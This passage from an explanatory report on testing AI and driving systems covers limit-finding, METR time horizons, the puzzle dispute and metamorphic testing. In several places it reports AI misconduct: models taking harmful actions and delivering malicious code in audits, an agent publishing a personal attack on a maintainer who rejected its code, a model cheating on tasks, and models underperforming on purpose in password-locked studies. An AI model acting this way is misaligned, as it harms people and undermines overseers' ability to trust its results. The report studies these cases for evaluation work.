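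More realistic tests should help, but realism is hard to achieve. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a trial in which the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

### Contrived scenarios and ordinary use

A sceptic can object that most users will never put a model in situations like these. AISI had disabled the filters that protect the public versions, and an automated audit creates an elaborate fictional scenario to tempt the model to misbehave. Anthropic considers the misconduct in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

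A single violation refutes a company's claim that its agent never deceives people, however odd the circumstances. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the violation may not recur in every replay, but testers can repeat the replay and report how often it does, as AISI did. The company can narrow its claim to the public version with its filters on, so that the July runs no longer count against it, but the narrower claim doesn't cover the researchers and trusted partners who use models without filters.

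The sceptic has a stronger case about rates. To convert an audit's failure rate into a rate in use, testers would need to know how often each kind of situation arises, as they do for importance sampling in driving, and nobody has that distribution for conversations. Even audits of similar conduct can produce very different rates. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both, at about 80% and 60%, so the audits are better evidence about which model is more dangerous than about how often any of them will do harm.

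Searching past records gives a rough idea of how rare a language model's worst conduct is. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and examined the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. But the scan relied on Claude to recognise misconduct, and an earlier, smaller scan had missed one of the four.

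The July incident is also less contrived than the objection suggests. AISI did not design the exercise to tempt anyone into deception. The task was hard, the instructions contained a mistake, and the agent had more access than it needed, all of which can easily happen in an ordinary office. Anthropic also cites a case that occurred outside any test. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

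## Finding the limits of what a system can do

Limit exploration maps the conditions in which a system works and those in which it fails, whereas falsification can stop at a single failure. A simulated collision in fog is enough to refute the claim that a car never hits pedestrians. But to decide when to take its cars off the road, the maker needs to know at what visibility the pedestrian detector starts to miss people, and whether that changes at dusk or in rain.

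A search for a counterexample works best in the worst conditions that the requirement allows. A tester looking for a limit learns little from those conditions, where everything fails, or from conditions so easy that everything passes. Suppose the detector finds a dummy at a visibility of 200 metres and misses it at 40. The tester tries 120 metres, halfway between, and keeps halving the gap between the lowest pass and the highest failure. Five runs narrow the limit to a band 5 metres wide.

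That works only if the same fog always gives the same result. The detector may find the dummy in seven runs of ten at 90 metres, so testers repeat each level and record a success rate. The limit depends on the rate they require. Ten passes in ten runs at 120 metres are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 passes without a failure. Testers therefore need few runs to find the fog in which the detector fails half the time, but far more to find the fog in which it almost never fails, which is what the maker would rather know.

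### Climatic chambers and flight envelopes

The climatic chambers that the Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions are sealed rooms where testers control temperature and humidity. They might cool a delivery robot five degrees at a time and have it pick up the same parcel at each step. If its arm works at −20 °C and stalls at −25 °C, the limit lies between the two. They then warm the robot up and test the arm again. A warning in the manual is enough if the arm recovers, but otherwise it needs a redesign.

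An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvring loads at which it can fly safely. Test pilots can't safely test an aircraft to failure, so they expand the envelope in stages from the middle outwards. One danger is flutter, a vibration of the wings that draws energy from the passing air and can destroy them within seconds. At each new speed the pilot sets off a small vibration, and engineers measure its damping, which is how quickly it dies away. Suppose the damping is 6% at 400 kilometres per hour, 5% at 440 and 4% at 480. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at 640, so the engineers set the limit well below that speed. They also keep the steps small, because damping can start to fall faster.

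This method depends on a measurement that worsens before the system fails. For a car, this could be its smallest distance from a pedestrian. But a neural network's output can change abruptly after a tiny change in its input, so testers have less reason to trust an extrapolation from the runs that passed.

### Checking the operational design domain

The maker of a driverless car usually declares in advance the conditions in which the car is meant to work, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. These conditions are called the operational design domain. Suppose the domain includes fog only down to a visibility of 100 metres. Testers have to check that the car works both on a clear day and at 100 metres, and find out how far visibility can fall below 100 metres before the car fails. If the car's detector begins to miss people at 95 metres, the margin is too small, because the sensor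 that measures the fog may be wrong by 20 metres.

The car must also recognise when it is leaving the domain and do something safe, such as pulling over. This needs its own test, because a car that handles every dry road in a city can still fail to recognise water it should not enter. Waymo, for example, issued a recall in May 2026 after its taxis had driven into flooded roads.

Testing limits one at a time can mislead, because conditions interact. The car may handle fog at 30 kilometres per hour and clear weather at 60, but not fog at 60. Six conditions with five levels each give 15,625 combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 runs can include every pair of levels from different conditions. That would catch the fog and speed problem, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when the road is also wet.

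### Searching for the edge of a neural network's abilities

Testers can't vary the shape of a road or a handwritten digit with a single setting, as they can with fog, so researchers have built programs that automatically search for the limits of what a system can handle. These programs use the evolutionary search described for simulators, but reward it for something other than finding the lowest score.

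DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella introduced in *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs where the system handles one and fails on the other. The edge of what the system can do must lie between them. When testing a driving system, DeepJanus describes each road by a few control points and moves them slightly to make a new road. It favours pairs whose members are close together, and pairs unlike those it has already collected, so that the pairs spread out along the edge.

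Riccio and Tonella searched for roads at the edge of what a neural network could handle when keeping a simulated car in its lane. For a well-trained network, almost all of these roads were unrealistic and broke the rules of good civil engineering. For a poorly trained one, many were roads that somebody might build, so only this network's limits mattered in practice. A domain check requires this comparison of where the limits fall, which a count of failures would not have provided.

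DeepHyperion, from Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), arranges the tests it generates in a grid, much like a map. The tester picks two or three features that people can understand, such as the number of turns in a road and the sharpness of the tightest turn, and divides their ranges to form the cells. The program measures the features of each road it generates and puts the road in the matching cell. If the cell already holds a road, the program keeps whichever brought the car closer to leaving its lane. It then alters a road from the grid and repeats the process, gradually filling the cells with the worst cases it can find.

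For the car and the pedestrian who must stay 2 metres apart, such a grid might look like this. Each number is the lowest score found in that cell, in metres:

| Visibility | Pedestrian at 1.2 m/s | At 1.8 m/s | At 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 100 m | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 50 m | −0.4 | −1.3 | Empty |

A falsification search could have stopped at any of the five negative cells. The grid also shows that the maximum pedestrian speed the car can cope with falls as the fog thickens, and that the car breaks the rule within a domain that goes down to 100 metres. It doesn't give failure rates, because each cell contains only the worst run. An empty cell could mean either that no such scenario can exist or that the program failed to generate one.

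The grid's coverage is easier to interpret than the measures that Guo and colleagues reviewed, many of which track activity inside the network. An engineer can decide whether a missing combination of fog and walking speed matters, but can hardly judge whether a missing pattern of network activity does. In 2023 Zohdinasab and colleagues published an improved version of the grid method that favors inputs that have helped to fill the grid. It exposed more failures than the original for five of six combinations of features, on the same digit classifier and lane-keeping network.

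The newer problem is to do this with realistic photographs, which can't be described with a few control points. Weißl and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, used an image generator that separates a picture's content from its style. Their tool, Mimicry, mixes features of one class into a picture of another until the classifier is close to changing its answer. On five image classifiers, it got closer to that point than two earlier methods. Human assessors also judged more of its pictures valid, which matters because a classifier's limit on pictures that people can't recognise is of little use. The earlier methods produced mainly corrupted pictures.

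### Difficulty ladders and the time horizon

To find the limits of a language model, testers can give it a series of tasks that run from easy to hard, called a difficulty ladder, and see where it starts to fail. They need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model, because otherwise a "hard" task would only be one that this model fails.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so two and eight hours average to four. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.

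Suppose the fitted curve for some model is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 4.2 − 0.7 × log₂(*t*),

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. That happens when log₂(*t*) = 4.2/0.7 = 6, so the 50% limit is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. METR calls this the model's 50% time horizon. At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.39, so log₂(*t*) = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.7 = 4.02 and the limit is about 16 minutes. Each doubling of the task's length roughly halves the odds.

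| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 3.5 minutes |
| 99% | 41 seconds |

METR publishes only the 50% and 80% horizons. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably. The last row of the table is therefore an extrapolation from the formula, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide for someone who needs reliability.

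A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, an old model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain most of that difference.

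### How well the longest horizons are known

In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In January she had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

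METR published its latest time horizons on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year.

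These figures required new tasks because the old set had too few long ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With so few tasks near the limit, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. In January, METR (2026) revised the suite and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the handful of tasks whose descriptions are public, and it fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained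 on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is good at this type of task, which involves making a program run better.

More oddly, the curve's shape can make a better record produce a shorter 50% horizon. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A logistic curve has only one slope, so occasional failures on trivial tasks make the whole curve fall more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply.

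The times humans need for tasks are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in any such collection probably include some whose length METR has overestimated, which exaggerates the longest horizons. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which makes horizons too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account, and horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

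The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the horizons would still double at the same rate. This would not hold if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether the error grew this way.

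Equal doublings of the time horizon need not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

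Cheating can make the limit impossible to state. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures is defensible for someone who wants to know how often the model completes tasks without cheating, but it mixes the model's ability with its tendency to cheat.

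### The puzzle dispute of 2025

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be made harder in steps by adding disks. The player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. A simple program can check every move, so there is no oracle problem.

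In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave four puzzles to the reasoning models of the time, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers took these results as evidence of a fundamental limit in the models' reasoning.

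The limit also depended heavily on the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about 100 moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle before its first error. In a river-crossing puzzle, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat with restrictions on who can be left together, its first error came after about four moves.

Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the experiment's design had produced the failures. The models had to write out every move, but the length of their output is limited. Some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short to save space. The river crossing test had a worse flaw, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it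 correctly.

The objection about length can't explain the whole result. If each move takes about ten tokens, listing the moves for ten disks takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well below Claude's limit of 64,000. The list alone would exceed the limit only with 13 or more disks, and accuracy had collapsed before that.

A collapse need not mean that the model stops understanding the puzzle at some size, because even a small chance of error per move adds up over a long solution. Suppose the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves seven disks (127 moves) in 88% of attempts, ten disks in 36% and 12 disks in under 2%. Its success rate drops sharply as disks are added, even though it is equally good at every move. Reducing the error rate tenfold would shift this drop by only about three disks.

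In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two most disputed experiments. They let the models solve the tower in stages instead of in one very long answer, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. In the river crossing, they kept only puzzles that have a solution, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The earlier failures on the river crossing therefore came from including unsolvable puzzles in the test, but the models' own limits explain at least part of the failure on the tower.

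Even that limit applied only to a model working alone. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, but gave it the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. Voting makes the error rate per move tiny, so the system can solve much longer puzzles before it fails. The system under test was the model together with the program that divided the work and counted the votes, and a critic could fairly say that the program did much of the planning.

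Newer models have also improved on their own. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. It did much better than earlier models on every puzzle in the collection and on other tasks that require several steps in sequence. The puzzles differ from Apple's, so the results don't give a new limit in disks, but they are hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling on multi-step reasoning.

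### When a test no longer reaches the limit

A series of increasingly difficult tests can find a model's limit only if the hardest tests are beyond it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025 with problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart.

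A saturated test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a model solves all 40 tasks on the top rung. By the zero-failure bound, it probably solves at least 93% of tasks of that kind, but its limit could be just above the top rung or far beyond it. Errors in the answer key also matter more at the top, because they can change a score by as much as the gap between the strongest models.

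The tests of GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning ran into the same problem. Astra solved so much of the collection that the test was close to saturation, and the testers could place its 50% horizon only between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The collection's designers had not expected to need a harder test for years. Earlier in the year, their median forecast was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

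Replacing a saturated test is expensive. To time three people on a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 120 hours of expert work, and some of the experts might fail. Faisal reports that the human times in METR's new suite are mostly estimates, and these difficulties are probably why. Epoch now also runs a benchmark of mathematical problems that nobody had solved when it chose them. These problems are hard enough, but a model's failure on one is difficult to interpret because the problem may have no solution of the kind requested, as was the case with the river crossing.

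### Dimensions that nobody varied

A map of how a system performs at different fog levels and walking speeds contains no information about pedestrians in wheelchairs. Similarly, a time horizon describes how success changes with task length only for the kinds of task in METR's collection. Most of those tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

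The November update therefore included work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest on the design task, rated "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below that bar. There are too few such tasks to fit a curve, so nobody can yet state a limit for this kind of work or predict when it will move.

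Epoch found a similar gap with tasks from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

The most pointed criticism comes from Ramez Naam, an author and investor, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

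Part of this gap comes from measuring task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and warns that those who already know the code would be faster. A repair that takes a newcomer four hours and the project's own engineer 30 minutes would count as a four-hour task on METR's scale but a half-hour task inside the company. Naam also compares the companies' figures with horizons inferred from other benchmark scores rather than measured directly on the same models. But even an eightfold familiarity effect would leave a factor of four or five, which messy work could plausibly explain. A manager deciding what to hand to an agent should give more weight to the office figures than to the chart.

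### Limits that better prompting or tools would move

A measured limit can also be too low because the testers didn't get the system to perform at its best, which evaluators call under-elicitation. The 20-disk tower is an extreme case, because the same small model would have failed long before 20 disks if someone had just asked it for the full list of moves. GPT-6 Astra is another, and no single number describes what it can do. Its 50% horizon is probably under an hour when it must answer at once, but about a working week when it can reason, use tools and correct its mistakes. The tasks differ, so the ratio between the two horizons is only rough.

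METR tries to reduce the problem by preparing each model on a small set of practice tasks, separate from the test tasks. It chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it, and fixes failures unrelated to the task. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks per model. Someone with six months and a strong motive may still get better performance from the model, and a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose.

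The claim determines how much elicitation is enough, just as it determines the right kind of user in a controlled trial. A company that claims its model can't help anyone build a weapon has to test it with the best prompts, tools and extra training that a determined person might use, because every improvement the testers overlook makes the model look safer than it is.

Researchers can check their elicitation methods by hiding an ability in a model and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore full performance without it. Further training on a few high-quality examples was often enough, but a tester who relied on ordinary prompts would have reported a limit that did not exist. The check resembles planting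 known faults to test a search program, and it has the same weakness, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one that nobody knows is there.

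## Metamorphic testing: checking outputs against each other

Suppose a program calculates sines to 100 significant figures. Hardly anyone can tell whether its answer for 1.234 is correct, but a second run can expose a mistake. Since sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every angle *x* in radians, the program should return the same answer for π − 1.234, apart from rounding. If the answers differ by more than that, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the sine of either number.

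Metamorphic testing gets round the oracle problem in this way. The tester starts with a source input, here 1.234, and transforms it into a follow-up input, here π − 1.234. A metamorphic relation links the two inputs to a condition that their outputs must meet. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)),

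where *f* is the system under test. For the sine program, *R*ᵢ is the condition *x*₂ = π − *x*₁, and *R*ₒ is the condition *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁). A violation is a case in which the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ but the outputs do not satisfy *R*ₒ. Once somebody has written the relation, a computer can apply it to any number of inputs that nobody has labelled.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* as a way to reuse tests that a program had already passed. Testers usually set such tests aside, but Chen and colleagues assumed that the program still had faults and built new tests from the old inputs and outputs to expose them.

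One example is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly places 25 sixth, so 18, the number before it, must be fifth, and 40, the number after it, must be seventh. But the program reports that neither is in the list, because one line of its code skips two places where it should skip one.

Another example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest, but the shortest route back must have the same length. This relation does not apply to a network with one-way streets, so testers have to check that a relation suits the system before relying on it.

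*Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) treats metamorphic relations as hyperproperties, which are requirements on several runs taken together. A single simulation can show a car breaking the rule that it stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, but testers have to compare at least two runs to find a violation of a metamorphic relation.

### Two relations for a pedestrian detector

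If testers mirror a street photograph, the detections must be mirrored too. Suppose the detector draws a box around a person from pixel 300 to pixel 380 in an image 1,920 pixels wide. In the mirrored image, the box should run from pixel 1,540 to pixel 1,620.

The detector will rarely match those numbers exactly, so the tester sets a tolerance. A common measure divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the second box runs from 1,550 to 1,630 and has the right height, the boxes share 70 pixels of width and cover 90, which gives 0.78. A tester would accept this with a minimum of 0.5 but report a violation with a minimum of 0.8.

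Mirroring suits a pedestrian detector because people can appear on either side of a street. It doesn't suit software that reads road signs, because it reverses the writing, or a complete driving system, because it puts traffic on the wrong side of the road.

The other relation is that adding rain to a photograph must not remove a nearby person from the detections. The relation runs in one direction only, so the detector may find someone in the rainy version whom it missed in the dry one. It also holds only up to a point, because heavy enough rain hides the person from everybody. Suppose testers add rain to 1,000 photographs, each showing one person within 20 metres, and ask human assessors to look at every photograph in which the detector loses the person:

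| Rain added | Detector loses the person | Assessors can still see the person |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 8 |
| Moderate | 25 | 25 |
| Heavy | 90 | 81 |
| Very heavy | 310 | 124 |
| Extreme | 720 | 36 |

The number of violations keeps rising, but at the extreme setting 95% of them are false positives, in which the detector made no error. The tester might therefore apply the relation only up to heavy rain. For worse weather, a relation about the whole car makes more sense, for example, that the car must not drive faster than it did on the same road in the dry.

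### Tests of driving software

*DeepTest* (2017) applied metamorphic relations to three neural networks that had come second, third and sixth in a public competition to steer a car from camera images. The steering angle should stay about the same when a program adds fog or rain to an image, blurs it or rotates it slightly.

Requiring exactly the same angle would raise many false alarms, because a car can safely follow slightly different paths. The researchers therefore allowed an error that depended on how accurate each network already was:

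(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE.

Here θₜ is the angle the network outputs for the altered image, θ̂ is the human label for the original image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The test needed labels, but it used each one for many altered images.

With λ at 5, the three networks produced 6,339 violations, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. One network accounted for 4,112 of those in fog. The researchers checked the violations by hand and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false positives.

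The counts depend heavily on the tolerance. In rain, there were 6,133 violations with λ at 1 and only 63 with λ at 10. Even a λ of 5 was generous, because for one network, with a mean squared error of 0.05, it allowed a squared error of 0.25. That is an error of 0.5, or 12.5 degrees on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. This tolerance probably helps explain why so few violations were false, but it also left many smaller errors uncounted.

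Rotation needed a further rule, because a road that appears tilted by 30 degrees may call for different steering. For rotation and other simple changes, the researchers counted violations only at settings that left the network's average error almost unchanged. This rule removes invalid tests, but it could also remove a setting where the network really fails on many images.

In 2018 Zhou and Sun tested Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that was already used in cars on the road. They examined the part that processes data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Apollo discards points outside a region of interest, which covers the road and its junctions, and then looks for obstacles inside it. The metamorphic relation was that adding a few points outside the region must not make an obstacle inside it disappear.

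Zhou and Sun added random points outside the region in 1,000 recorded frames for each test. A frame normally had more than 100,000 points before this. Apollo lost at least one obstacle in 2.7% of the frames with 10 extra points, 12.1% with 100, and 33.5% with 1,000. In one frame, Apollo no longer detected a pedestrian after 10 points were added.

These figures may be too low, because Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles. If one real obstacle vanished and one imaginary obstacle appeared, the frame passed. Baidu's engineers confirmed the error, which Zhou and Sun had reported eight days before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber used its own software, so their result does not explain that crash.

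People chose the relations in these studies, but *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system in which language models extract relations from traffic rules, select the ones that fit a given road scene, and produce the altered images. One relation is that the car should slow down if an image editor adds a collision to the road ahead. In tests on six driving systems with scenes from two regions, the method produced violation rates up to 20.55% higher than the alternatives.

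A higher violation rate makes a test better only if the violations are valid. Hand-written relations produced a slightly larger share of valid follow-up images than the researchers' method did. The researchers attribute their method's higher violation rate to the wider range of changes it makes, including crashes and dust storms.

Image generators also make it harder to know what else has changed in a picture. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) keeps the altered scenes close to the originals by running the generator at a strength of 0.2, on a scale where 1 would largely discard the original. Simulated weather can still differ from real weather. DeepTest made its rain with photo-editing filters, so its violations show that the networks mishandled filtered images. Finding out whether they also mishandle real rain requires a drive in it.

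Relations can also help testers tell which collisions in a simulator search were avoidable, since some happen whatever the car does. Enişer does this by comparing related starting situations. Suppose a driving program gets through heavy traffic safely but crashes when the tester removes one of the other cars and changes nothing else. The program has failed at an easier version of a problem it can solve, so better driving would have avoided the crash.

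### Language models

Cho and colleagues have carried out the largest study of metamorphic testing on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated relations for software that handles human language, and collected 191 different relations. They then built a tool, LLMorph, that applies 36 of these relations.

Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now superseded, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. In all, they ran about 561,000 test groups, each made up of a source input and its follow-up.

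*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from a later model, GPT-4o. A passage stated that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and the question was which features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown", because the passage named none. After the tool added extra spaces to the text, the model answered "cirque".

On average, 18% of groups violated the relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for LLaMA 3 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied much more between relations than between models. The highest rate, 80%, came from swapping the two names in a one-way relationship. If Anna is Ben's mother, the model should name the opposite relationship when asked about Ben and Anna. The lowest rates were close to zero. In one of these relations, the first of three statements implies the second and the second implies the third, so the model must not call the first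 and third contradictory.

That low rate may be due as much to the relation as to the models. For each pair of statements, the relation ruled out only one of the three answers a model could give, and a model that always answered "neutral" would never have violated it.

#### How many violations were false

Cho and colleagues drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. Three researchers divided these among themselves and judged whether the model had really made a mistake. Of the 967 violations they checked, 62% were real mistakes. The share of false positives ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

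The most common cause of false positives was a faulty follow-up input. In one case, the tool was supposed to misspell a word without changing the question, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul". A model that can't answer a question about the "apitpul" of Chile has not necessarily made a mistake. In other cases, the relation required a different answer, but the tool changed the text too little to justify one.

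Other false positives came from comparing the outputs. LLMorph uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are in meaning, and by default treats them as equivalent if the score is above 0.8. It often failed to recognise that "unknown" and a longer answer meaning the same thing were equivalent, which caused 31% of the false positives in question answering. In the task about relationships, two different answers could both be right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

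The comparison can also miss real failures. The researchers chose thresholds that caught only 75% of the true violations in a preliminary sample. Testers could use a stronger language model to compare the answers, but it would also make errors, as the judges in automated audits do.

If 62% of all the violations were real, the models made a mistake in about 11% of the test groups. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers sampled rare and common violations equally. It also rests on judgements that another reader might dispute.

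Earlier metamorphic tests of language software, which Cho and colleagues compared with their own, had false positive rates of up to 57%. DeepTest's rate was far lower, at 2%, partly because of its wide tolerance. Another reason is that a little fog barely changes the right steering angle, whereas one wrong letter can change the meaning of a sentence.

A language model may also give different answers to the same text. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 groups that had failed, for a total of ten runs each. Only 28% failed every time, and 62% failed in at least six runs. The researchers conclude that this instability is not a major concern. But the other 38% failed in five or fewer runs, so a tester who reports a violation after a single run may be reporting something that rarely happens. The researchers did not rerun the groups that had passed, some of which might have failed in other runs.

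### Newer models and agents

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies up to April 2026. One of them tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on yes-or-no questions, with changes such as typing errors and synonyms. In some settings, the models changed more than 30% of their answers. Both models are now old too, but the test avoids one weakness of the LLMorph study because a program can compare "yes" with "no" without judging their meaning. A badly chosen synonym could still have changed a question's meaning.

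Testers can compare an AI agent's actions instead of its messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Oslo on Friday, and then makes the same request in other words. The agent's two messages may differ, but the airline's records should contain the same booking. Zheng and colleagues describe a benchmark, ReliabilityBench, that uses such relations. The tester has to restore the same flights and prices before the second run, or a changed fare could produce a false violation.

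Testers can also use relations to detect when an agent succeeded inefficiently. In another of the studies, testers altered the scenes in which simulated household robots planned their actions. If a robot found a more efficient way to do the task in the altered scene, its original plan had worked but was not the best one.

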